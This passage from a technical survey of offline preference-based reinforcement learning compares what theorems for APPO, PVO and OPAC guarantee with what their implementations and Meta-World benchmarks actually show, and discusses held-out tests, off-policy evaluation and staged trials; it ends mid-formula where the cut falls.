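OPAC looks best on coverage and rate together, but its rate depends on the size of the policy class Π. Ren and Xie's bound has a hidden factor that grows with log|Π|, and Π must contain every policy that the rounds can produce. If Π is as large as Kang and Oh allow for APPO, log|Π| can grow in proportion to the number of rounds K. The shortfall then scales like √(K/n) + 1/√K, where n is the number of pairs. This is smallest at K = √n, where the data needed to reach a shortfall of ε again grow like 1/ε⁴.

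The better rate holds if the policy class Π stays small as the rounds accumulate. It does when the value functions are linear in fixed features, because a sum of linear functions is still linear. But a sum of a thousand neural networks generally doesn't fit into one network of the same size. The gap between 1/ε² and 1/ε⁴ in the table therefore partly reflects different assumptions about the policy class.

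OPAC's optimization is also harder than APPO's because OPAC has no model of the dynamics and must estimate Bellman errors from single logged transitions. The squared error of f at one step then includes the variance of the next state's value, even if f is exactly right. Ren and Xie remove this variance by subtracting the smallest squared error that any function g in the class achieves on the same target. Each round thus requires minimizing over f and the reward while maximizing over g. One could train three networks with alternating gradient steps, but this has the same problems as FREEHAND's relaxation.

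The methods also make different assumptions about their function classes. OPAC requires Bellman completeness for every candidate reward. APPO and PVO don't, because they learn the dynamics, but the true dynamics must then be in the class P. For a robot with cameras, P must include a model that correctly predicts the probabilities of future images. APPO also needs a class that contains the value function of every policy it might produce. PVO's theorem states the same assumption, although its proof uses only the value function of the best policy.

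### Do the theorems cover the programs that ran?

The programs behind the APPO and PVO experiments differ from the algorithms in the theorems in several ways.

| | In the theorems | In the programs |
|---|---|---|
| Compared behavior | Whole episodes | 25-step segments |
| Labels | Random, with Bradley–Terry probabilities | Computed from true returns, with a tie if they differ by 12.5 or less |
| Value of the next state | Average under learned dynamics | Value of the one logged next state |
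| Later rewards | Count fully | Discounted by 0.99 per step |
| APPO's policy | Exponential updates, mixture of all rounds | Gradient steps with a bonus for randomness, latest policy |
| PVO's policy | Best action under f | Weighted imitation of logged actions |
| Training | Exact minimization | 250,000 gradient steps |

The mixed data consist of 500-step episodes, so a segment is a twentieth of an episode. A theorem for segments would have to add up errors over all twenty segments, and the data would have to cover the best policy's behavior in the middle of an episode as well as at its start. Discounting changes the goal, because a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of its size and one 500 steps away for less than 1%. Much of reinforcement learning theory already uses discounted values, so this difference is probably the easiest to remove.

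No reward function produces the thresholded labels under the Bradley–Terry model. Two segments whose returns differ by 12 count as a tie, while a difference of 13 decides the comparison with certainty. If three segments have returns of 0, 10 and 20, and each pair is compared equally often, the fitted returns are about 0, 0.76 and 1.51, with the lowest set to zero. The order is correct, as are the proportions in this example, but the fitted returns are too small by a factor of 13. The reward-model bound doesn't apply because it assumes that the fitted differences approach the true ones.

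Random labels on the original scale would make the bound valid but nearly useless. If return differences can reach 12.5, κ is about 270,000, and the required number of labels grows with κ². When two returns are close, the thresholded labels are much less noisy than the theorem assumes, and they are also much less informative about small differences.

When transitions are random, using the one logged next state changes which value function has the lowest loss. Suppose the first step of a task leads randomly to a good or a bad state. The two actions give rewards of 10 and 8 in the good state, and 2 and 0 in the bad state. The log contains all four outcomes equally often, and the learned reward r̂ is exactly right.

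With expected next values, the true value function has a value alignment loss of zero. With logged next states, its average loss per pair is 32, because random variation in the next state now counts as error. The lowest possible loss is about 17.3, and the function that achieves it gives both actions in the good state the same value. A learner that minimizes this loss would therefore not discover that one of those actions earns two points more, even with unlimited data.

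Kang and Oh tested this substitution, and it had no consistent effect on success rates (last column of the success-rate table). But the robot-arm simulator computes the next state from the current state and action without randomness, so one logged next state already gives the correct average. The test therefore supports the substitution for such simulators but gives little evidence about tasks where the next state is partly random.

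PVO's theorem relies on the maximum over next actions, but its program uses an expectile with α = 0.7, so the earlier counterexample to IQL applies, with a sure 6 on the left and a rarely found 10 on the right. Even with the true rewards and unlimited data, the program gives the state on the right a value of 2.1 and goes left. The data satisfy the theorem's coverage condition, and the theorem's greedy policy would go right and earn 10.

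The program also imitates logged actions, a safeguard missing from the theorem's algorithm, whose greedy policy may choose an action that never appears in the log. This makes the program more cautious, though it is less accurate in another respect, and the bound accounts for neither effect.

The bound in APPO's theorem contains log|A|, where |A| is the number of actions. A robot arm's motor commands are continuous, so |A| is infinite. Dividing the commands into a finite grid would make |A| finite, but the experiments use a policy network that outputs continuous actions.

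The choice of λ is a larger gap. In the program, Kang and Oh put the coefficient on the estimated lead instead of the penalty, so the loss is 0.03 times the lead plus the penalty. Dividing the loss by 0.03 puts it in the theorem's form, with a λ of about 33. The theorem also sums the lead over the steps of an episode, while the program averages it. Correcting for this with 25 steps would raise λ to about 830.

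The theorem requires λ to exceed C_tr, which is 34 million for 25 coin tosses. If the best policy is deterministic and the logged motor commands contain continuous noise, C_tr is infinite, and no λ is large enough. A finer coverage coefficient could be finite in that case, but nobody has estimated it for these tasks. Kang and Oh report that APPO learns with a wide range of coefficients and does best with a tuned one. The value of 0.03 is therefore empirical, and the proof doesn't explain why it works.

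Kang and Oh call APPO computationally efficient because each step is an ordinary neural-network training problem, but gradient descent isn't guaranteed to find the minimum. The proof still holds if every round's f comes within ξ of the lowest possible objective, and the final shortfall then grows by at most ξ. FREEHAND has a similar error tolerance, but nobody has a practical way to attempt its search. With APPO and PVO, researchers can at least run an optimizer on the objective from the theorem, though they can't measure how far the result is from the true minimum.

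## How far can benchmark results stand in for a guarantee?

The theorems about APPO and PVO don't cover the programs that people run, and IQL with a learned reward has no comparable theorem. The evidence that these programs work therefore comes from experiments. Many of the experiments use Meta-World, a collection of simulated tasks in which a robot arm presses buttons, opens drawers or moves objects.

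### The usual test

Kang and Oh followed a 2024 protocol in their APPO experiments. Each of the eight tasks has one fixed log of behavior, and the learner gets 500 or 1,000 labels computed from the true reward. Every 5,000 training steps, they run the current policy in the simulator and record how often it completes the task. The reported success rate is the average of the last five evaluations in each run, averaged over five runs with different random seeds.

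The table shows success rates in percent on the replay data with 500 labels. "Two-stage" is IQL with a learned reward, which Kang and Oh reran for their 2026 paper on PVO. The second column shows IQL with the true rewards.

| Task | True rewards | Two-stage, 2025 | APPO | Two-stage, 2026 | PVO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press a button from above | 88.3 | 10.1 | 53.5 | 18.9 | 56.8 |
| Same, with a wall in the way | 56.3 | 0.3 | 64.3 | 14.2 | 39.4 |
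| Close a box | 93.4 | 29.1 | 18.2 | 27.8 | 31.0 |
| Turn a dial | 75.4 | 61.4 | 81.0 | 74.6 | 82.7 |
| Sweep | 98.3 | 87.0 | 26.8 | 90.9 | 87.7 |
| Sweep into a hole | 78.8 | 28.4 | 24.1 | 21.0 | 37.9 |
| Open a drawer | 100.0 | 98.0 | 87.7 | 98.2 | 99.5 |
| Pull a lever | 98.5 | 79.3 | 75.8 | 85.3 | 93.9 |
| Average | 86.1 | 49.2 | 53.9 | 53.9 | 66.2 |

In the 2025 results, the two-stage method succeeded 87% of the time at sweeping but almost never at pressing the button behind the wall. APPO succeeded 27% of the time at sweeping and 64% of the time at pressing the button. Both used the same reward model, so the difference comes from how each learned a policy from it.

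The 2025 paper also ranks five methods on each of the 16 combinations of task and label count. APPO has the best average rank, 2.1, followed by the two-stage method at 2.3, Inverse Preference Learning and Preference Transformer both at 3.1, and DPPO at 4.4.

These averages depend heavily on the choice of tasks. Averaged over both label counts, APPO leads the two-stage method by five points, but the two-stage method does better on five of the eight tasks. Without the two button tasks, APPO would trail by 12 points.

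PVO's lead on the replay data is more even. It beats the 2026 run of the two-stage method on seven of eight tasks, by 11 points on average. On the mixed data, PVO leads by eight points on average, but nearly all of that comes from the dial task. The two-stage method is ahead on five of the other seven tasks.

Changing the data can affect success rates as much as changing the task. On the button-behind-the-wall task, PVO's success rate is between 39% and 48% with replay data but only 3% to 5% with mixed data. APPO's average success rate over all eight tasks falls from 55% to 24%.

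Other methods vary even more across tasks. Kang and Oh tested Flow to Better, the 2024 method by Zhang and colleagues that imitates generated trajectories, with its default settings and 1,000 labels. It succeeded 98% of the time at opening the drawer and 63% at sweeping into the hole, compared with PVO's 28% at sweeping. It never succeeded on the other six tasks.

### From eight tasks to a ninth

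Someone with a new task can learn from these tables that PVO is a sensible first choice, but can't use them to predict its success rate. Even among tasks with the same simulated arm, the rates range from about 3% to 100%. A different robot or way of collecting data would add uncertainty.

Results also vary widely between runs. APPO averages 64% on the walled button task, with a standard deviation of 21 points across seeds. With five runs, a 95% confidence interval for the average extends from about 38% to 90%, so the result doesn't show that APPO beats the 56% reached with true rewards. A user who trains only once faces more uncertainty than this interval shows, because single runs vary more than the average does.

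The failure probability δ in a sample-complexity guarantee is taken over the datasets that the behavior policy might have generated. In the benchmark, every run on a task uses the same log and seeds change things like the networks' starting weights, so variation across seeds doesn't show how much results would vary across datasets.

Testing alone could support a similar claim for a single task. Showing with 95% confidence that at least 95% of datasets lead to a good policy would require 59 independently collected datasets and no failures. Five successes out of five would show, with the same confidence, only that at least 55% do.

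The benchmark also measures success rate, while the bounds limit the shortfall in return. On some tasks, Flow to Better's returns improved during training even though its success rate stayed at zero.

The results also don't show how quickly errors shrink as labels are added. When the number of labels doubled from 500 to 1,000, APPO's average success rate rose from 53.9% to 56.1%, but its success rate at sweeping fell from 27% to 17%. PVO's success rate at pressing the unobstructed button fell from 57% to 43%. Differences of this size could be due to chance, given how much results varied between seeds, and two label counts are too few to estimate a rate.

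### Good policies from wrong rewards

A high score doesn't always mean that the learner made good use of the reward. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced the true rewards in stored data with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true rewards with their signs reversed. They trained five offline algorithms, including IQL and CQL, on 15 datasets of simulated running, walking and hopping and on 15 Meta-World tasks. With ten seeds per setting and some additional experiments, they trained about 16,000 policies.

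On several hopping and walking datasets, the two algorithms with provable pessimism generally performed well with all three wrong rewards, and in a few cases their policies beat policies trained on the true rewards. IQL sometimes performed well too. CQL was more sensitive to the wrong rewards and failed almost completely with them on the walking datasets.

Li and colleagues attribute this to a "survival instinct". A pessimistic learner assigns low value to situations missing from the data, so it avoids actions that lead to them. In the hopping task, an episode ends when the robot falls, so the data contain nothing about what follows a fall.

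For example, suppose a robot earns 0.5 per step for hopping forward, and an episode lasts 1,000 steps unless the robot falls. Reversing the signs makes the stored reward −0.5 per step. Suppose the learner assigns −1, the lowest possible reward, to every step after a fall. Hopping to the end scores −500, while falling after 200 steps scores −100 − 800 = −900. Maximizing the total reward still favors hopping, even though the stored rewards penalize it.

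This works only if the behaviors that last are mostly good ones. If the log also contained a robot standing still for 1,000 steps with a reward of 0, standing still would score highest under the reversed rewards. Li and colleagues call the favorable case a positive data bias. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm can then find a near-optimal policy with any reward from a given class, even if the true reward isn't in that class. The theorem still requires the data to cover the best policy.

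The negative results fit this explanation. In the running datasets, every episode lasts 1,000 steps, so survival doesn't separate good behavior from bad. In most of those cases, policies trained on wrong rewards did no better than imitation. They also did worse than policies trained on true rewards on replay data for hopping and walking, where several kinds of behavior can keep an episode going.

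Li and colleagues suggest training on wrong rewards as a routine check. They take the worst of the policies trained on the three wrong rewards and divide the best achievable return by the gap between that return and the policy's own. If the best achievable return is 100 and the worst policy earns 80, the score is 100/20 = 5. If the worst policy earns 20, the score is 100/80 = 1.25, which means performance depends much more on the correct reward.

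Li and colleagues' Meta-World results don't transfer directly to the preference experiments. They changed the simulator so that an episode ended as soon as the arm succeeded, while failed attempts ran until a time limit. Pessimistic learning then favors success under any reward, because the data don't show what would follow a timeout. In the original simulator, every episode lasts 500 steps, so this advantage generally disappears.

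### Datasets on which the reward matters

Before testing OPRL, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) ran a similar check in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They replaced the rewards in 17 offline datasets with zeros or each dataset's average reward, then trained policies by advantage-weighted regression. The table shows average returns over three seeds for five of the datasets. The last column is apparently a random policy's score, since it is the same for every dataset with the same robot.

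| Dataset | True rewards | Constant average | Zeros | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 104.4 | 56.5 | 55.0 | 49.5 |
| Medium maze | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 | 44.8 |
| Hopping, medium-quality data | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 | 18 |
| Running, medium-quality data | 4,096 | 3,984 | 3,898 | −286 |
| Running, expert data | 468 | 511 | 493 | −286 |

In the mazes, removing the reward information eliminated most of the gain over a random policy. On five of the running and hopping datasets, training with a constant reward worked better than training with the true one. Shin and colleagues kept only the five datasets that showed at least 20% degradation by their measure, and set aside the other 12 as poor tests of reward learning.

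A learned reward can look impressive on the datasets that OPRL set aside. On the medium-quality hopping data, OPRL's best rule for choosing queries scored 94% and a constant reward scored 104%, on a scale where a random policy gets 0% and a policy trained with the true rewards gets 100%.

If all rewards are zero, all advantages are zero too, so advantage-weighted regression just copies the data. This partly explains the result without appealing to a survival instinct.

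Some of these results may also reflect poor training. With true rewards, the running policy scored only 468 on expert data, far below the 4,096 it reached on medium-quality data. When training on the true reward produces such a weak policy, replacing that reward with a constant can't lower the score much. These comparisons are therefore better evidence about this algorithm than about the datasets in general.

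Choi and colleagues built the replay datasets used in the APPO and PVO experiments to reflect the effect of estimated rewards, as they explain in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the paper that introduced LiRE. The agents that produced the data succeeded only about half the time, so the logs contain many failed attempts, and copying everything or merely staying near the data isn't enough. Kang and Oh report that learners fail on these datasets when the rewards are random or constant.

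Success on these datasets is therefore good evidence that the labels supplied useful information. It doesn't show that the learned reward is accurate, since many inaccurate rewards can favor the right behavior. But accuracy can matter a great deal. In two simulated walker tasks, Yang and colleagues, who developed FB-PbRL, found that rewards learned from preferences clustered in the middle of the range and matched the true rewards poorly. Policies chosen with the learned rewards earned much less than those chosen with the true rewards.

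### Computed and human labels

In the usual Meta-World test, a program rather than a person labels each pair of clips by comparing their total rewards. Rewards normally range from 0 to 10 per step, so the total for a 25-step clip ranges from 0 to 250. The program declares a tie only if the totals differ by 12.5 or less. It therefore detects any average difference above half a point per step, and it never makes a mistake.

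A person might miss such a difference, or change their mind when they see the same pair again. A 25-step clip may also show them too little of the task to judge. Another advantage of computed labels over human ones is that Meta-World's rewards give credit for progress, such as grasping an object, so a comparison can be informative even when neither clip shows success.

In a pilot study by Shin and colleagues, six people each answered 100 randomly chosen queries to teach a program where the goal was in the medium maze. With these human labels, OPRL's best query rule scored 122.6, compared with 134.6 with the true rewards and about 35 with all rewards set to zero. That is 87% on a scale where a random policy gets 0% and the true rewards give 100%, compared with 86% for the same rule with computed labels.

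Human labels did about as well as computed ones here, although the two experiments may have used different numbers of labels. The task was also easy to judge, because participants only had to see which path came closer to a goal. Combining everyone's answers worked better than using a single participant's answers in most cases, possibly because it gave the query rule more pairs to choose from.

A ranking of methods based on computed labels may not hold when people provide the labels, because people may not judge the way a method assumes. Contrastive Preference Learning did worse than the two-stage method on human-labeled walking data, which may be an example of this.

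In more recent work, Wang and Zhou tested their algorithm with real human feedback on eight Meta-World tasks and reported results competitive with leading methods. Yang and colleagues found that FB-PbRL remained robust when they added noise to the labels. Adding noise is a useful test for random mistakes. But people can also make the same mistake consistently, for example by always preferring smoother movements to faster ones, and more labels from the same people would not correct that.

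### Settings that an offline user can't test

Offline algorithms have settings to choose, such as APPO's λ or the advantage weight β in IQL. Kang and Oh compared values of λ by running the trained policies in the simulator and measuring their success rates. A hospital with stored patient records couldn't try several treatment policies on patients to see which setting was best.

The two runs of the two-stage method suggest how much such choices can matter. In 2025, Kang and Oh used β = 3. In 2026, they tried 3 and 10 and chose 10. The method's average over both label counts on replay data rose from 50.0% to 56.3%, passing APPO's 55.0%. On mixed data for sweeping into the hole, with 1,000 labels, its success rate rose from 8.5% in the first paper to 95% in the second.

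The change in β may not be the only reason, because the 2026 paper lists datasets three times as large for both comparisons, and the researchers created the mixed data separately for each paper. Still, an apparent advantage for APPO disappeared when the same researchers reran its main competitor.

Choosing settings by test results can also inflate reported scores. Suppose two settings are equally good on a task, and individual runs vary with a standard deviation of 19 points, as APPO's did on the unobstructed button task with 1,000 labels. The average of five runs then has a standard error of about 8.5 points. If researchers run each setting five times and report the better average, they overstate the true success rate by about five points on average.

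An offline user can use held-out preference labels to find which reward model best predicts judgments, but not which β leads to the best policy, because β doesn't affect the reward model. The learned value function could rank the policies, but it contains the same errors that may have distorted their training. Importance sampling avoids those errors, but it can require an enormous number of trajectories when episodes are long.

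Reusing settings from published work is a reasonable alternative. PVO makes this easier because it needs no settings beyond those of IQL. But settings that work well on one dataset may not work on another. Kang and Oh kept APPO's recommended settings for the mixed data, and its average success rate there was 24%. An offline user who did the same would have discovered the failure only after deploying the policy.

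### What repeated testing has achieved

Benchmarks test the whole program, including the approximations that the theorems leave out. They can reveal failures that no proof predicts, as the mixed data did for APPO. They also give a more realistic idea of how many labels a method needs. PVO learned to turn the dial with about 100 labels, whereas FREEHAND's bound required about 140 million in the earlier example with 25 steps.

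The tests have also become more demanding. Researchers now use datasets on which constant rewards fail, and they compare new methods with a well-tuned two-stage baseline. The comparison in the 2026 paper is more credible because Kang and Oh reported results that made their own earlier algorithm look worse.

Evidence is strongest when the same change helps in several settings. PVO's new loss improved three different offline algorithms, and PVO stayed ahead of IQL and APPO on the dial task as the share of random data rose from 0% to 100%. If PVO and the two-stage method were equally good and the tasks were independent, PVO would win on at least seven of eight tasks only 3.5% of the time.

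But in the same comparison on mixed data, PVO wins only three out of eight. On locomotion tasks with 500 labels, PVO's return was 465 to IQL's 300 for running, but 792 to IQL's 927 for walking. The new loss improves results on many tasks, and a user with a simulator can check whether it does so on a given task. Without a simulator, the user has to judge how closely the new task and its data resemble those in the benchmark.

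## Would a bound make a method more reliable in use?

Proving a sample-complexity bound for a method doesn't change how the method behaves. If someone proved one for IQL with a learned reward, the policies it trains would succeed as often as they do now. A bound can justify a prediction about the result, but only for a user who has as much data as the theorem requires and good reason to believe its assumptions.

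### How much data the theorems ask for

In Kang and Oh's bound for APPO, the required number of labeled pairs grows like C_tr² κ² H log(|R|/δ) / ε². For the sigmoid, the curvature constant is

κ = e^(r_max) + 2 + e^(−r_max),

where r_max is the largest possible return. This is about 5 for returns up to 1, 150 for returns up to 5 and 22,000 for returns up to 10, and the bound contains its square.

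Suppose returns range from 0 to 5, episodes have 25 steps and C_tr is 10. Let the logarithm be 20, which corresponds to about 24 million candidate rewards at δ = 0.05. To come within 0.5 of the best policy, the theorem then requires

10² × 150² × 25 × 20 / 0.5² ≈ 4.5 billion

labels, before the unspecified constant. The experiments used 500 or 1,000. A C_tr of 10 is also generous. Spread evenly over 25 steps, it means that the best policy's action probabilities exceed the behavior policy's by only about 10% at each step.

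We can also fix the number of labels at 500 and solve for ε, which gives about 1,500. No policy can fall short by more than 5 points here, so the bound is vacuous, meaning it rules nothing out. With these settings, it stays vacuous up to about 45 million labels.

Rescaling returns doesn't avoid the problem, because in the Bradley–Terry model the range of returns also determines how consistent the judge is. The table keeps the other settings and limits the shortfall to 10% of the largest return.

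| Largest return | How often the judge prefers the best trajectory to the worst | κ | Labels required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 5 | 130 million |
| 5 | 99.3% | 150 | 4.5 billion |
| 10 | 99.995% | 22,000 | 24 trillion |

No range of returns brings the requirement below about 100 million.

Five hundred labels may still be enough, because the bound covers the worst case and most tasks may need far fewer. Part of the excess comes from κ, which is calculated as if the two returns in every comparison were as far apart as possible. One over the sigmoid's slope is 150 at that distance but only 5 when the returns differ by 1 point. A proof that could use 5 throughout would cut the requirement to about 5 million labels.

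At 500 labels, then, APPO has no more of a numerical guarantee than the two-stage method. Some theorists say they don't use their bounds as predictions. *SafeExplorer* (2026), which concerns reinforcement learning with recovery interventions, contains a bound with a leading factor of about 200,000, although the largest possible return at the same settings is 1,000. The paper says it does "not read the inequality quantitatively" and keeps only the structural claim that reducing one particular term tightens the bound. But a smaller upper limit on a loss doesn't guarantee a smaller loss, so the paper also tests the claim in three simulated environments.

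### What a near-optimal policy can still do

Even a bound with realistic numbers would not guarantee safety, because it limits only the average shortfall. If returns range from 0 to 5, a policy that earns 5 in 90% of episodes and 0 in the other 10% averages 4.5, which is within 0.5 of perfect. Few people would call that policy reliable if a return of 0 means the robot hit someone.

The bound also measures performance by the reward behind the labels, so it doesn't protect against consistent mistakes by the judges. And it assumes that the environment stays the same after the data is collected, so it doesn't cover a robot whose gripper has since worn down or a different group of patients.

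### Can a user check the assumptions?

Single-policy coverage is hard to check because it depends on the best policy, which the user is trying to find. Even for a known policy, C_tr is a maximum over all trajectories, including those missing from the log. A thousand stored episodes are too few to estimate well the probability of a trajectory that occurs once in a million episodes.

A user can make sure the data cover a known policy when collecting them. If one skilled operator produced a tenth of the episodes, no trajectory is more than ten times as likely under the operator's policy as in the log, so C_tr for that policy is at most 10. The theorem that Zhan and colleagues proved for FREEHAND allows any target policy, so with enough labels it would guarantee a result close to the operator's. This is weaker than near-optimality, and if the log shows who produced each episode, imitating the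 operator is a simpler way to achieve it.

Realizability is easier to refute than to confirm. If a larger network predicts held-out labels clearly better than a smaller one, the smaller class probably doesn't contain the true reward. But a class can fit every stored comparison and still contain no function that correctly scores behavior outside the data.

Under the Bradley–Terry assumption, a judge who prefers A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time should prefer A to C 88% of the time. Testing this requires repeated judgments of the same pairs, which a dataset of randomly chosen pairs rarely contains.

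The usual assumption about summed rewards has done poorly in tests of how people judge. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), Knox and colleagues found that their regret model described human preferences better than the summed-reward model did. They also proved that the regret model identifies the set of optimal policies when given unlimited preferences generated by the model itself, while the summed-reward model sometimes doesn't under the same condition.

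Methods that assume people judge by summed rewards nevertheless work well in practice. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) tries to explain this by examining what these methods learn when people actually judge by regret. Hejna and colleagues showed that this mismatch can be harmless. So a method can still work when a false assumption makes a theorem about it inapplicable.

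The most easily overlooked assumption is that the logged state contains everything relevant. If the state is a camera image that leaves something relevant out, the learner may need the whole history as its state. Per-step coverage is then no better than trajectory coverage, as Jiang and Xie point out.

People may also have acted on information that isn't in the log. Suppose nurses give a drug mainly to patients who look unwell, and nobody records how patients look. The drug will seem harmful, and more data of the same kind will only make the wrong conclusion look more certain. The problem may not be detectable from the log.

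### What theory is good for when its numbers are not

The strongest case for bounds is Che's argument that knowing the conditions under which they hold can save researchers from endlessly tuning a model on a problem that can't be solved with the data they have.

One of Che's examples concerns ordinary offline learning with observed rewards. Suppose the function class contains the value function of every policy, and the data cover every policy. The amount of data required can still grow with the number of states if the data consist of separate transitions from arbitrary states, but an algorithm exists that avoids this growth if they consist of complete episodes.

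The difference comes from misleading transitions. A dataset for a cleaning robot might include transitions that start with the robot on a shelf it could never reach by itself. The learner can't tell that these situations are unreachable, and they distort its value estimates. The number of episodes in the positive theorem grows like H⁷, where H is the episode length, so doubling the length multiplies the number by 128. That formula is impractical for planning how much data to collect, but the advice to record whole episodes is easy to follow.

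Theory can also guide how people choose actions while collecting data. Jiang and Xie describe a common practice in one-step problems, such as recommending articles, where engineers make a running system choose at random a small part of the time. If the system picks uniformly among five articles 10% of the time, every article has at least a 2% chance of being chosen. Any future policy is then at most 50 times as likely as the old system to choose a given article. Over many steps, the guarantee is weaker for whole trajectories because the ratios multiply.

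Proofs have also led to better training losses, such as the value alignment loss in PVO and the modified penalty in χPO. Experiments can test these losses even when the theorem doesn't cover the final program.

Counterexamples may be the most useful theoretical results for someone worried about safety. The lack of a theorem for IQL leaves open whether it will work on a given task. But the example in which IQL gives up a reward of 10 for a guaranteed 6 shows that it can fail when good actions are rare in the logs, which is a reason not to use it on such data.

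### When the proof describes a different program

Chi, Chen and Wei (2025) devote most of their tutorial, *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, to algorithms with strong guarantees, but they caution that large applications such as robotics may not meet the assumptions behind those guarantees. They write that heuristics like conservative Q-learning and advantage-weighted regression often handle poor coverage better than the theoretically optimal methods. They give no new experiments to support this judgment, but it is notable because they prove such guarantees themselves. They also think many modern systems draw on both theory and heuristics.

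Castro (2025) makes a sharper criticism in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*. Researchers define an algorithm in the mathematics of Markov decision processes but write a program that follows the definition only loosely. Castro cites several studies in which performance depended more on settings than on an algorithm's mathematical properties. In one case, researchers reported that SimPLe outperformed an older method, Rainbow, at learning Atari games from little data. Another group then tuned Rainbow properly and found it significantly stronger.

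In the Atari games, a program can differ greatly from its definition. Many programs clip every reward to between −1 and 1, so a reward of 1,000 counts the same as a reward of 1. They train with discounted rewards, but researchers report undiscounted scores. The "state" is usually a stack of the last few screen images, which may not show the full situation in the game.

Castro's paper recommends stating exactly how each part of the program and the benchmark corresponds to the formal problem, rather than abandoning the mathematics. For APPO and PVO, that statement would include the short segments, thresholded labels and logged next states that make the programs differ from what the theorems cover. A user could then see which parts of the proof still apply, instead of assuming that the guarantee covers any program called APPO or PVO.

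### Testing the reward model on held-out preferences

Without a usable bound, the easiest precaution is to keep some labels out of training and check how well the reward model predicts them. This test has its own guarantee, which Jiang and Xie call the foundation of supervised learning. With n held-out labels, the measured error rate is within √(log(2/δ) / (2n)) of the true one with probability at least 1 − δ. At δ = 0.05, the margin is 14 percentage points for 100 labels and 4 for 1,000. The formula contains no coverage coefficient or class size because the model is fixed before the test.

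But the result applies only to pairs like those in the dataset. In the earlier example with 10,000 comparisons of A and B and a single comparison of C and B, a held-out sample of 100 pairs would include C about 1% of the time. The reward model could pass the test while giving the worst action the highest reward. The score is also hard to interpret by itself. If the two returns in each pair differ by about 1 point, even the true reward predicts only about 73% of the labels.

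### Estimating a policy's value from the log

Off-policy evaluation estimates the value of a new policy from data that another policy produced. In preference-based learning, the log contains no rewards, so the evaluation also depends on a learned reward. If that reward overrates C, the evaluation will too. A separate reward model trained on other labels would make different random errors, but it can't correct the value of C if those labels never include C.

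Importance sampling works when the new policy stays close to the old one. With 10,000 episodes of 25 steps and returns between 0 and 5, Jiang and Xie's formula gives an error of about 0.3 at 95% confidence, leaving out constants, if the new policy makes no action more than 1.1 times as likely as before. If that limit rises to 1.5 times, the error is about 14, nearly three times the range of returns.

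Fitted Q-evaluation avoids this growth by learning a value function for the new policy. But its settings also need tuning, and the obvious test for choosing them is misleading. Suppose an action gives no immediate reward and is equally likely to lead to a state with a reward of 10 or a state with a reward of 0. The table compares the true value function with a wrong one.

| | Value of the action | Value of the good state | Value of the bad state | Average squared error, first step | Average squared error, second step |
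|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 5 | 10 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Wrong values | 5 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 6.25 | 6.25 |

The wrong function here has half the total squared temporal-difference error of the right one, because the squared errors include randomness in the transition. OPAC has to correct for this.

van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026), in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, propose a better test. They multiply each temporal-difference error by the difference between two candidate functions at that state and action, then average over held-out transitions. Luck cancels in this average, because the errors are not squared. In the example, the true function scores 0 and the wrong one about 3.1, leaving out a penalty that the method also subtracts. With many candidates, the method picks the one whose worst score against any other is lowest.

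The guarantee compares the chosen function with the best candidate, so it doesn't help if every candidate is bad. One version also requires a condition that depends on the unknown dynamics. Another replaces that condition with an estimate of how much more often each state-action pair occurs under the new policy than in the data.

In experiments, the simpler version was competitive with an earlier method from *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (2025). That paper also proposed a protocol for testing such methods on data from a simulator, where researchers can compute the true values. So the evidence for these methods comes from simulators, much like the evidence for the policies they are meant to evaluate.

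### Tests that can reject a policy

A different approach seeks a guarantee for one finished policy instead of for a training method. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) follows a framework known as Seldonian algorithms:

1. Split the data into two parts.
2. Use one part to choose a candidate policy.
3. Use the other part to compute a high-confidence upper limit on the candidate's unsafe behavior.
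4. Return the candidate if the limit is low enough, and otherwise report "No Solution Found".

For a language model, one could generate answers to 300 held-out prompts and have people check them. If none is unsafe, the true rate of unsafe answers on such prompts is below 1% with 95% confidence. This requires no assumption about coverage or the reward class, but it does depend on the checkers recognizing unsafe answers. A robot's new policy may reach states that are not in the log, so the third step would again need off-policy evaluation. With long episodes, the limit could be so loose that the test rejects nearly every policy.

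*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that a Seldonian algorithm can certify the solution it returns but can't regulate a policy that someone else has already trained.

### Staged trials

Eventually, a careful user has to try the policy in the real environment. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes from an impossibility theorem that offline learning can't replace online experiments in general. Its example is a branching tree in which only one path leads to the best outcome, and data that miss this path don't show which way to turn at the start. The example shows why no analysis of the log can make up for missing behavior, but it is less convincing about the advantage of experimenting, because an online learner would also have to search about 2^H paths.

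A trial can begin with a few supervised episodes and expand if they go well. Frequent failures show up quickly. A policy that fails in 10% of episodes has a 95% chance of failing at least once in the first 29. Rare failures take much longer to rule out. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than one episode in 10,000 ends in serious harm takes about 30,000 episodes without serious harm.

In preference-based tasks, even a real episode doesn't come with a numerical score, so people have to watch the new policy and compare it with the old one. These comparisons are valuable because they cover what the new policy actually does, including any actions that rarely appeared in the original labeled data. But they take time, and the people judging the trial won't see some harms, such as a treatment's effects years later.

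## Which theorems are still missing?

Inequalities from earlier sections already give bounds for Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL) and for labels on short segments in favorable cases. But Inverse Preference Learning (IPL), as run in practice, can't have a general bound in stochastic environments. For rewards that depend on history, a lower bound rules out efficient learning unless the rewards have extra structure.

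### The fast rate with ordinary training

FREEHAND needs on the order of 1/ε² labeled and unlabeled pairs and coverage of one good policy, but nobody can run its search. The missing algorithm would have the same guarantee but solve only standard training problems, such as maximum likelihood and least squares. The number of these problems should grow polynomially with H and 1/ε, and the proof shouldn't assume that the policy class is small.

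OPAC, the 2026 algorithm by Ren and Xie, comes closest. One of its flaws is easy to repair. The proof for numerical labels sets the weight on the penalties to

β = 2√( H(C_st + 1) / ε_stat ),

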